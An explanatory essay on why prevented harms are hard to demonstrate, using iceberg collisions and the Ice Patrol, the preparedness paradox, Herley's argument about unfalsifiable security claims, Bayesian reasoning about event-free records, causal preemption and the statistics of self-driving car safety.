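# Why safety is harder to demonstrate than catastrophe

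## What a prevented harm is

A prevented harm is a harm that did not occur but would have without some precaution. Vaccination, levees, fire codes and aircraft inspections are meant to prevent harm, and the people who pay for them eventually ask whether they worked. The question is hard to answer because no one can observe what would have happened without the precaution.

The *Titanic* struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic at 23:40 on 14 April 1912 and sank in two hours and forty minutes. More than 1,500 of the 2,240 people aboard died, according to *Coast Guard's International Ice Patrol* (Johnson, 2026). An observer can record the hour, the position and the number of dead. Brian Hill, of Canada's National Research Council, listed more than 560 collisions between ships and icebergs over about two centuries, mostly from old shipping newspapers. His list gives each ship's name and position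 and, where he could find them, its speed, the size of the iceberg, the damage and the deaths. It appeared in the report on the 2000 season by the International Ice Patrol, the service that maritime nations set up after the *Titanic* sank to find icebergs and warn ships about them.

Suppose the captain of a second ship receives an ice warning, steers south for some hours and reaches New York late. Hill's list would not include this ship. An observer can record the warning, the change of course and the delay, but cannot tell from the ship's log whether it would have hit anything on the old course, since most ships that crossed these waters hit nothing. Any benefit from the detour is therefore a guess. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* argues that people blame the *Titanic*'s captain for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have credited him for missing it.

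### Counterfactuals, base rates and event-free records

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the safety measure. For a ship that changed course, it is the voyage on the old course. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so anyone who claims that a measure prevented harm has to estimate one. The estimate usually starts from the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs per year, mile or person without the measure.

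The years before the Ice Patrol are an obvious baseline for iceberg collisions. *Paint and bombs try to save ships from Titanic fate* (le Roux, 2012) reports Hill's count of 170 collisions in the 25 years up to 1912, or 6.8 a year, and 57 from 1980 to 2005, or 2.3 a year. Hill also estimates the odds of hitting an iceberg at about one in 2,000, half what they were in April 1912. The danger has therefore fallen by two thirds when measured by collisions per year, and by half when measured by the odds. The two figures can both be right, because the yearly count depends on how many ships sail and the odds for a single ship do not. A base rate is therefore of little use unless it specifies what is being measured.

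An event-free record is a period of operation in which nobody reported a harm of a given kind. The International Ice Patrol has a well-known one. During the ice season, it publishes a daily limit, a line on the chart that encloses all known icebergs. Hill wrote in the Patrol's report that since the Patrol began, no ship in the Grand Banks area, off Newfoundland, had struck an iceberg outside the limit, while more than 130 had struck one inside it. Michael Hicks of the Patrol told le Roux that no skipper who heeded its warnings has ever hit an iceberg.

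### Three claims that travel together

Anyone who says that the Ice Patrol has prevented another *Titanic* is claiming that icebergs endanger ships, that no disaster of that size has happened since, and that the Patrol is the reason. People often give evidence for one of these claims and assume the other two.

The danger is easy to establish here. *International Ice Patrol* (Reaves, 2022) describes a flight of about eight hours in April 2022 on which a Patrol crew saw 239 icebergs drifting south, and the collisions inside the limit show how such ice damages hulls. We can also safely say that no second *Titanic* has sunk, because the loss of a large liner would be very hard to overlook.

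It is much less certain that the Patrol caused the decline, because much else changed after 1912. *Ship Collisions with Iceberg Database*, which analyzes an enlarged version of Hill's list with about 670 collisions, attributes part of the decline to the Patrol and part to shipborne radar, which arrived after the Second World War. It also reports that ice was unusually severe in the late nineteenth century, that conditions eased from the mid-1920s, and that passenger traffic shrank as emigration to North America fell. Radar, milder ice and lighter traffic would each have reduced collisions even without the Patrol.

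If mild ice explained the whole decline in collisions, they should have risen again in later years when the ice came back. Hill found in his 2001 conference paper that ice was more severe around 1950 and again in the 1970s and 1990s, with no real corresponding increase in collisions, which suggests that monitoring and detection had made a difference. The later analysis, which has more cases, shows an increase during the bad ice of the early 1990s. The evidence for some protective effect is therefore decent but mixed, and it doesn't separate the Patrol's contribution from radar's.

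The event-free record outside the limit is limited evidence of prevented harm. Ships there have little ice to hit, and they might well have crossed the icy area unharmed too. The ships inside also differ from those outside, because many are trawlers that fish among the ice or freighters bound for ports behind it, and they cannot simply go round.

### Four explanations of a quiet outcome

Suppose that experts warn of a disaster, people take a measure against it, and nothing happens. At least four explanations fit.

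The measure may have worked. In July 2016 a badly extinguished campfire started a wildfire in the mountains of Colorado. Eight houses burned down completely and eight others in the same forest survived. As Kelman, Prados and colleagues, in *We rarely hear about the disasters that were avoided*, recount, an organisation called Wildfire Partners had certified all eight survivors for following its advice to use fire-resistant materials, clear vegetation that burns easily and store woodpiles away from the house. The burned houses are about as close to a visible counterfactual as ordinary life provides. (They are still not a perfect one: owners who seek a certificate may differ from their neighbours in other ways, or live on easier ground.)

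Kelman and his co-authors counted a case as an avoided disaster only if a major hazard struck, no major casualties or disruption followed, and preventive work completed beforehand was the reason. This test is sensible because the arrival of the hazard removes most of the doubt about whether the danger was real. But it excludes every measure that stops the hazard itself. If the campers in Colorado had put their fire out properly, there would have been no wildfire, and the case would not have counted.

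The danger may also have been exaggerated, though not necessarily through dishonesty. The 25 years behind the figure of 6.8 collisions a year overlap with the severe ice that Hill found between 1880 and 1900. A careful person in 1912 who projected that rate forward would probably have predicted too many collisions, even if the Patrol had never existed, because the ice was about to ease.

When luck prevents a harm, the danger is as large as people said and the measure does little, but the bad event doesn't happen this time. From outside, this looks like an exaggerated danger. The International Ice Patrol counted 22 icebergs south of the 48th parallel in 1999 and 843 in 2000. A useless warning system introduced in 1999 would have looked excellent in its first year. Luck can also limit the harm after an accident has begun. When the cruise ship *Explorer* hit an iceberg off the Antarctic Peninsula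 in November 2007 and sank, all 154 people aboard survived, and Hill told le Roux that good weather and a passing ship had averted a catastrophe.

Finally, the harm may have occurred without anyone noticing. *Ship Collisions with Iceberg Database* lists 3,422 known deaths since 1800 and estimates that scores more people must have died on ships for which no record exists. Its sources are mostly North American and British, so it probably omits collisions in the waters east of Greenland unless many people died. The total may also include deaths that icebergs did not cause, such as those of the 480 people on the *City of Glasgow*, which vanished in 1854 and is traditionally said to have hit an iceberg. Slow injuries are also easy to miss. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of noise at work, which can cause hearing loss that may appear only later.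 A factory can therefore go years without a reported accident even though noise is damaging its workers' hearing.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and for icebergs they probably are. Further evidence affects them differently. A longer quiet period makes luck less plausible, but it doesn't help distinguish a measure that worked from a danger that was never there, because we would expect quiet in either case. That requires evidence about the hazard itself, or about people who faced it without the measure. If nobody is looking for the harm, more quiet years provide no further evidence.

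### The preparedness paradox and two ideas close to it

When precautions succeed in limiting damage, people tend to conclude that the danger was exaggerated and the precautions were unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. Commentators have applied the idea to the Y2K computer repairs and to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

The phrase is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it in July 1949, at a congressional hearing about a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay, to describe a dilemma of military budgets: spending enough to keep the army ready might bankrupt the country, but spending less would leave the army unable to do its job. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger used it for executives who felt well prepared for geopolitical changes that they could do nothing about. People began using it again with COVID-19, for the error of judging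 a threat by the damage that remained after people had acted against it. Marginal Revolution calls much the same thing the prophet's paradox, in which the more people believe the prophet beforehand, the less they credit him afterwards. Surveys and election returns can test whether voters withhold the credit.

There is some evidence on how the error might arise. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reviews experiments which found that a warning can have less effect on people who have already taken the risk and come to no harm. A working safeguard gives people the same kind of experience. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* reports that the Israeli public has come to see rocket fire less and less as a personal risk, possibly because the Iron Dome missile defence system reassured it. It also reports that rockets killed or injured civilians who had disregarded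 safety instructions in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014. Iron Dome may not be the cause, since people also get used to threats with no defence in place. Levees are said to have a similar effect, as residents come to think of the land behind them as free of floods and build on it.

The preparedness paradox is easy to misuse as an argument. It applies only when a precaution worked, so citing it can't show that one did. When a predicted harm doesn't occur, we would expect the public to think the forecaster exaggerated, whether the warning prevented the harm or was simply wrong. In either case, the forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it.

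The difficulty of demonstrating a prevented harm is often confused with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in *Strategy of prevention* (1981). In Rose's paradox, a measure greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person who takes part. This can happen because a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose later used Down's syndrome as an example. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and so 51% of the cases. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but accounted for 13% of the cases. The paradox doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, since a driver who wears a seat belt for forty years and never crashes can know that they gained nothing from it and also know that belts save many lives.

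A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that brings about its own failure. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall, they repent, and God spares it. The term describes what caused the outcome, while the preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. It would have occurred if the Ninevites had decided that Jonah's warning was baseless. Either can occur without the other, since people may credit a prophet whose warning averted a disaster, and they may also come to dismiss a levee that was built without any prophecy.

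### Frequent harms and rare ones

The effects of prevention are sometimes visible. A cyclone in November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another in 1991 killed 139,000. Recent cyclones there have each killed dozens. Kelman and colleagues attribute the fall to a long programme of education, warnings, evacuation and shelters, which included volunteers who cycled round villages with megaphones. Other explanations are weak. The danger has not gone away, since the storms have grown stronger and the population larger. Luck is unlikely to explain low death tolls in storm after storm, and tens of thousands of deaths would not go unnoticed. The programme almost certainly saved lives, though which part saved the most is debatable.

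This is possible because the hazard keeps coming back. A medical measure called the number needed to treat shows how much frequency matters. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit, and it equals one divided by the difference between the risk without the treatment and the risk with it. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that this number therefore depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how well the treatment works. If a treatment halves the risk and one person in ten would otherwise fall ill, 20 people must take it to prevent one case. If the risk is one in 10,000, 20,000 people must take it. The treatment works equally well in both situations, but in the second its benefit is one fewer case among 20,000 people, only two of whom would have fallen ill without it.

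Icebergs show both ends of this scale. Before 1912 there were nearly seven collisions a year of all sizes, enough that the later fall to about two is clear and only its causes remain to be argued. Disasters on the scale of the *Titanic* are too rare to show such a trend. The *Titanic* is the only loss of more than a thousand lives in two centuries of records, and it sank before the Patrol existed. The worst losses to icebergs that the database lists since then are the 43 people on the tanker *Svend Foyn* in 1943 and the 95 on the *Hans Hedtoft* in 1959. The count of *Titanic*-scale disasters has therefore gone from one to zero, as it would have if the Patrol had prevented several of them, and quite possibly also if it had prevented none.

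## What logic and probability allow an absence to prove

Much computer security advice is as hard to test as the claim that the Ice Patrol prevented another *Titanic*. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) argued that no observation could show a security measure to be unnecessary. Most of his examples involve passwords, but the argument applies to any claim that people need a precaution to avoid future harm.

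### Why no observation removes a measure

A claim that something will happen, with no date attached, can be proved true but not false. One example is the claim that someone will eventually guess a certain six-character password. A correct guess would prove the claim, but fifteen years without one would not disprove it, because the guess may come tomorrow. (Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.)

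Calling a password secure means saying that nobody will ever guess it. We can observe that a password is insecure when an attack succeeds, but we can't observe that it is secure.

No observation can refute the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. A counterexample would have to be a shorter password that we know is secure. We can find plenty of shorter passwords that nobody has guessed yet, but we can't establish that any of them is secure. The same reasoning applies to an arbitrary requirement, such as that a secure password must contain the name of a fish.

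A claim that a security measure is sufficient, unlike a claim that it is necessary, can be refuted by a single successful attack on someone who took the measure. Herley warns that people slide from "this is enough" to "this is required" without noticing that they have replaced a testable claim with an untestable one. For example, a random password of more than 40 characters is presumably enough to defeat guessing. Every such password that survives supports both the claim that this length is enough and the claim that nothing shorter will do, and supports them equally, but evidence could only contradict the first claim.

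Herley concludes that security measures accumulate, because a new or even imagined attack is a reason to add one, while no observation is a reason to drop one. The result can be absurd. Experts tell everyone to use a different password for each account, because this is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. Herley cites a calculation that doing this for 100 accounts, with random 40-bit passwords, would require memorising 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 places of pi. No one can say which measures to skip, because their benefits haven't been measured. A survey of 231 security experts found that they disagreed widely about which advice mattered most. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley's conference talk on the same argument, adds that useless measures take resources away from sensible ones.

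The argument builds on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must run some risk of being wrong. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, illustrate this with swans. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The claim that a system is secure resembles "all swans are white", since it covers every future day, whereas the claim that it is insecure resembles "there is a black swan somewhere", which one sighting would prove and no finite search could refute. Popper wanted scientists to make general claims and then look for exceptions. "Everything without measure X is insecure" is also a general claim, but only a system without X that is known to be secure could refute it.

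*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security researchers follow Popper by revising their claims whenever someone finds a counterexample. This is good advice for claims that a defence is sufficient, but it doesn't help anyone remove a security measure, because the counterexamples are successful attacks, which show that a system needed more protection.

Herley and van Oorschot note that many philosophers regard Popper's rule as incomplete, and that Popper himself once called Darwinism untestable and later took it back. But Herley's practical complaint is that people will go on making a mistake if no evidence could reveal it, which doesn't require the rule to be a good definition of science.

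### Attempts to escape the argument

We can instead define security as meeting a stated goal, such as withstanding a certain number of guesses, and check whether a password meets it. But an attacker who installs a keylogger, a program that records what the user types, gets a long password as easily as a short one. So we can infer outcomes from meeting the goal only if we also assume something about what attackers will do.

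Another approach is to prove mathematically that an attack can't succeed. Cryptographers do this, and Herley accepts it as a way to show that a method is sufficient. However, the proofs depend on assumptions about attackers. If a proof assumes that attackers can't solve some mathematical problem, a successful attack will show that the assumption was wrong. But if an argument for longer passwords assumes that attackers can get a site's password file, no observation will show that they can't.

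A more modest expert might claim only that a measure improves security. If people who change their passwords regularly suffer less fraud than people who don't, that supports the claim. If the two groups fare equally well, the expert can reply that the measure is a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. The expert can also reply that attackers may have found an easier route for now, or that the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference. If one user in a million falls victim each year, Herley estimates that a significant difference would probably take millions of users and several years to appear.

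This case is hard because all three replies are sometimes correct. But an expert who would accept better outcomes as proof, but not equal outcomes as disproof, has made an unfalsifiable claim.

### Claims with a period or a rate

Herley's argument doesn't apply when a claim specifies a period or a rate. "Someone will guess this password within ten years" was a testable claim about his own password, and it would have been false. If an expert says that attackers guess one in ten such passwords a year, we should expect about 100 break-ins a year among 1,000 accounts. A year without any would show, for practical purposes, that the expert was wrong.

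Herley generalises this by asking people to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks, so we should compare deaths on sinking ships that had enough boats with deaths on those that didn't. The condition has to be definite. Herley's example of a bad one is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because whenever no attack comes, the expert can say the attackers weren't motivated enough. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he advises managers to describe the evidence that would convince them a policy is wrong, and to worry if they can't.

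The logical result is correct but narrower than the slogan that security claims are unfalsifiable. It covers only claims of necessity, and claims of improvement that don't say when the improvement should show. Its importance depends on how common such claims are, and Herley found that nearly all claims in password advice were of these kinds. He could not find an organisation that supported the common recommendations (long passwords, special characters, regular changes, never writing them down) with evidence of better outcomes or with a testable claim. Nobody was getting any feedback about these measures, but as Herley says, that doesn't mean they are useless.

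The idea that measures can only accumulate seems too strong. In the interview, Herley says that experts got a lot wrong about passwords and took decades to realise it. Since they did realise it, people can evidently abandon a measure without strictly refuting it, although this kind of correction is slow and unreliable. They may notice that the measure is very burdensome, or that most attackers use methods it doesn't affect.

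A stated rate is also less helpful than it seems for many of the precautions people care about most. Someone could claim that without the Ice Patrol, icebergs would sink a large liner every fifty years, but nobody can observe the Atlantic without the Patrol while it operates and nearly everyone heeds it. Password advice is easier to study because many people ignore it.

### Absence as evidence by degrees

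Most claims about risk can't be strictly refuted. Even the expert who predicted 100 break-ins could have been right and extremely unlucky. Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, explains why Popper's kind of refutation doesn't work for probabilities. A theory is false if something happens that it rules out, but it isn't necessarily improbable if something happens that it makes very improbable. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win a fair lottery, but we don't conclude that the lottery was rigged whenever somebody wins.

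According to Sober, an observation supports a theory only in comparison with another. It favours the theory under which it was more probable. The likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other, measures by how much. Asking whether ten quiet years support a safeguard therefore makes no sense unless we say what the alternative is.

This also refutes the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) examines the saying mainly through fossils. A fossil halfway between two species would be good evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor, but only weak evidence, because so few animals leave fossils that we would probably have found nothing even if the two species did share one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the general reason in a passage that Econlib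 reprints. Our confidence in a theory today has to be a weighted average of the confidence we would have after seeing a piece of evidence and after not seeing it. So if seeing it would change our confidence, not seeing it must change our confidence in the opposite direction, at least slightly.

For a safeguard, the sign is a disaster. Suppose that if the safeguard works, there is a 1% chance of disaster each year, and if it fails, a 10% chance. Bayes' rule tells us how to update:

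odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 if the safeguard works and 0.90 if it does not, so one quiet year favours "works" by 1.1 to 1. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, if it works and 0.90¹⁰, about 0.35, if it does not, so they favour "works" by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 72% confident that the safeguard works, and someone who began at 20% should be about 39% confident. The ten quiet years are evidence that the safeguard works, but they would also occur about one time in three if it did not.

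A disaster has a probability of 0.01 if the safeguard works and 0.10 if it fails, so it favours "fails" by 10 to 1. To cancel that, we would need about 24 quiet years, since 1.1²⁴ is a little under 10. The order of events doesn't matter. A disaster in the first year followed by 24 quiet ones leaves us roughly where we began, and so does a disaster after 24 quiet years. It is therefore quite reasonable for one accident to undo the confidence that people built up over two decades. (It would not be reasonable for them to conclude that the safeguard certainly fails, since a working one still allows a disaster every century or so.)

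If the danger is a hundred times rarer, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01% with a working safeguard and 0.1% with a failing one. The safeguard still cuts the risk by nine tenths, and a disaster still favours "fails" by 10 to 1. But a quiet year now favours "works" by only 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009 to 1, so it takes about 2,560 quiet years to offset one disaster. This is because the weight of a quiet year depends on the difference between the two yearly risks, which has shrunk a hundredfold, while the weight of a disaster depends on their ratio, which hasn't changed.

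Watching many similar systems at once can shorten the 2,560-year wait. A hundred chemical plants with the same safeguard supply a hundred plant-years every year, so they could produce that record in about 26 years. Self-driving cars need so many failure-free miles before their record shows much about fatal crashes for the same reason. The reasoning also applies to Herley's attack on one user in a million. If a measure halves that risk, a year without a single attack among a million users favours "the measure works" over "it does nothing" by only about 1.6 to 1.

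These figures assume that each year is an independent trial, which it often isn't. If a run of mild winters keeps icebergs away from the shipping lanes for a decade, ten quiet years may provide little more evidence than one. The figures also assume that we know both yearly risks, but the dispute is usually about the risk without the safeguard.

Comparing only two theories leaves out the possibility that there was never any danger, in which case a quiet year was certain. Ten quiet years favour "no danger" over "the safeguard works" by about 1.1 to 1, so a long quiet record slightly favours people who say the precaution was unnecessary over people who say it succeeded.

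### Harms that nobody notices

Herley assumes throughout that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. Without that assumption, he says, no claim about outcomes would be testable. It is a large assumption in computer security, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice the theft.

Bayes' rule still applies when some disasters go unnoticed. Suppose that people notice only half of them, as might happen with slow leaks of a toxic chemical, whether or not the safeguard works. The chance of a year with no reported disaster rises from 99% to 99.5% if the safeguard works, and from 90% to 95% if it fails. These chances are now closer together, so ten years without a reported disaster favour "works" by only 1.6 to 1. A reported disaster still favours "fails" by 10 to 1, because halving both chances of a report leaves their ratio unchanged.

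| Yearly risk if the safeguard works / fails | Share of disasters noticed | Ten event-free years favour "works" by | Event-free years that offset one reported disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 10% | All | 2.6 to 1 | 24 |
| 1% / 10% | Half | 1.6 to 1 | 50 |
| 1% / 10% | One in ten | 1.09 to 1 | 254 |
| 0.01% / 0.1% | All | 1.009 to 1 | about 2,560 |
| 0.01% / 0.1% | Half | 1.005 to 1 | about 5,120 |

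The record becomes even less informative if detection fails along with the safeguard. Suppose one inspector at a plant is responsible for both preventing and reporting leaks. If she is careful, there is a 1% chance of a leak each year and she reports every one. If she is careless, there is a 10% chance of a leak and she reports one in ten. The chance of a reported leak is 1% a year in both cases, so neither a clean record nor a reported leak is evidence of whether she is careful.

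Better detection therefore often helps more than a longer wait. In the table, noticing every disaster instead of one in ten cuts the required record from 254 years to 24. But an organisation that starts looking harder will probably report more harm at first, so its record will look worse even though it has become more informative.

### The catcher and the wall

In these calculations, "works" meant only that the safeguard lowers the yearly risk. People who run a safeguard usually want to claim that it prevented a particular disaster. The usual test of that claim is whether the disaster would have happened without the safeguard, but this test gives odd results when there is more than one safeguard.

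The philosopher Michael McDermott published the standard example in 1995, and John Collins developed it in his 2000 paper "Preemptive Prevention." Someone catches a ball that was flying toward a brick wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the ball from breaking the window? Taking away either the catch or the wall would have made no difference, because the other would still have stopped the ball. But if we take away both, the ball breaks the window.

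People have conflicting intuitions about this case. The ball never reached the wall, so if anything saved the window, it must have been the catch. But the window was never in danger, because there was a brick wall in front of it. Collins also considered a version with a second catcher in place of the wall, and there he thought the first catcher did prevent the ball from hitting the window. The difference seems to be that a person might drop the ball, while we don't take seriously the possibility that it might pass through bricks.

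*Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, builds this into a formal definition of causation. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in some suitable situation, such as one where the backup had failed. The modeler has to decide which situations to allow. The catch is a cause of the window's survival only if the model allows the ball to get past the wall.

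There are good reasons, independent of any favoured answer, to think that the but-for test is too strict. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), David Lewis describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but nobody doubts that Suzy broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reports that everyone now accepts this conclusion about causes, and extends it to harm. In its example, Batman is harmed by a fatal heart attack even though a cannonball was about to kill him anyway.

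Causal claims about prevention are more contentious than those about breaking bottles. Halpern and Pearl discuss a bomber with two escorts. Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would have destroyed the bomber, and if he had missed, the other escort, Hillary, would have shot it down. They count Billy's shot as a cause of the mission's success, since it would have been essential if Hillary had failed. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, reaches the opposite verdict in a similar case. Suzy trips Billy as he runs to catch a ball, and the ball breaks a window. Her trip is one of the causes. But if a friend had been standing by, ready to shove Billy aside, Collins says that the trip would not have been a cause. It is hard to see why a backup should stop an act from being a cause in one case and not in the other, and a safety budget probably shouldn't depend on whether a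 safeguard with a backup counts as a cause.

Sometimes both safeguards act at once, as when two valves close on the same pipe and either would have stopped the leak. Lewis thinks it is unclear in symmetrical cases like this whether each safeguard is a cause or neither is, but that we can still call the combination a cause. For safety purposes, it is most useful to say that the two valves together prevented the leak, because it would have happened if neither had closed. There may be no further fact about which one prevented it.

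### Crediting one layer among several

Applying the but-for test to one layer at a time can lead someone to remove too many. An accountant who asks whether the plant would have been safe without the first valve will correctly answer yes, and will get the same answer about the second. If the accountant then removes both, the pipe leaks. Each valve was sufficient, but neither was necessary. Herley says people lose this distinction when they add measures, and they can lose it just as easily when they remove them.

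*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a small warehouse fire that a night worker puts out before the smoke reaches the sprinkler sensor. According to the paper, the sprinklers prevented no damage because they never came on. That is right about this fire, but whether the owner should keep the sprinklers depends on what happens on nights when the worker is asleep or at the other end of the building.

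Suppose that 1,000 attacks reach a system with an outer and an inner layer of defence, and that each layer independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. The outer layer stops 900 attacks and the inner layer stops 90 of the remaining 100, so together they stop 990 and 10 get through.

If we credit each layer with the attacks it stopped, the outer layer gets 900 and the inner layer 90, although they are equally good and would swap scores if they swapped places. If we use the but-for test, each layer gets 90, because removing either one would let 100 attacks through instead of 10. That leaves 810 of the 990 prevented attacks uncredited. If each layer's managers claim every attack their layer would have stopped by itself, they claim 900 each, or 1,800 in total, which is more than the number of attacks. Splitting the 990 equally would be a convention for sharing credit and would not show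 what caused what.

So it is best to ask how much harm the layers prevent together, and how much more harm would occur if we removed a particular one. Those questions have definite answers even when "which layer prevented the harm?" doesn't. The second answer depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If the inner layer shares the outer layer's weakness and misses exactly the same attacks, it adds nothing, and all 100 get through.

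Evidence about a backup has to come from the occasions when the layer in front of it failed. In the example, we can judge the inner layer only by the 100 attacks that reached it, not by the 900 that the outer layer stopped. It stopped about nine in ten of those 100, but it might stop a different share if it worked alone, because in real systems the attacks that get past the outer layer are likely to be the difficult ones.

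## Records of operation without accidents

In the calculations about quiet years, we assumed that we knew the risk with a working safeguard and with a failing one. Someone who runs a new system usually knows neither. They have a record, such as 300 operations without a death or a million flights without a crash, and want to know how low a failure rate it supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 300 times and no patient has died. If the true risk of death is p, the chance of 300 survivals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a risk of 5%, that chance is about one in five million, so we can dismiss a risk that high. At a risk of 1%, it is just under 5%. At a risk of 0.1%, it is 74%, so the record barely helps us distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from no risk.

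Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance of such a clean record falls to 5%. For n trials, that gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so after n trials with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For the surgeon, the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

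This limit means that if the risk were 1% or more, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the risk is below 1%, but that chance would also depend on how plausible a low risk was before operation began. The rule assumes that the risk stays the same throughout, that one trial doesn't affect the next, and that someone would have noticed a failure.

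### How many miles a car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive that far without a single death, which would take 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Much less driving is needed for more common harms. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

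If someone dies, the test can continue, but it must cover more miles. Let m be the number of deaths expected over the test distance at the human rate. The chance of no deaths is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3.0. The chance of at most one death is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by the human rate gives 435 million miles. The same method gives the distance for any number of deaths.

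| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the shortest version of this test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing, and even a car with a tenth of their rate would fail about one time in four.

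Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this with 95% confidence, and more than 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, we would expect about 124 deaths at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by about ten in either direction. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. The distance grows so fast because halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed.

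Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the death rate for human drivers were fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish, before the public began using self-driving cars, how often the cars kill people.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven nearly as far as the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. Its latest published total is 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total was about 220 million three months earlier, and Waymo (2026) put its pace in June at more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion would take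 more than 50 years.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes fewer than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The last row works out at about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo could establish this with so few miles because the reduction is much greater than the 20% in the RAND example, and because serious injuries are more common than deaths.

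The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. We would expect roughly this pattern if the software drives well, since a careful driver can avoid most collisions at an intersection but can't do much about a driver behind them who brakes too late.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types. It found 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, as reported in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human Progress lists reductions from the same study of 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists. Since that study, the overall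 reduction has barely changed, while the mileage has grown almost fivefold and the service has spread to new areas.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

All these percentages depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways in the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles and dividing a city's crashes by its miles would understate the rate at which human drivers crash by almost half. Waymo then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

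The allowance for unreported injuries is the easiest step to dispute, because it is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

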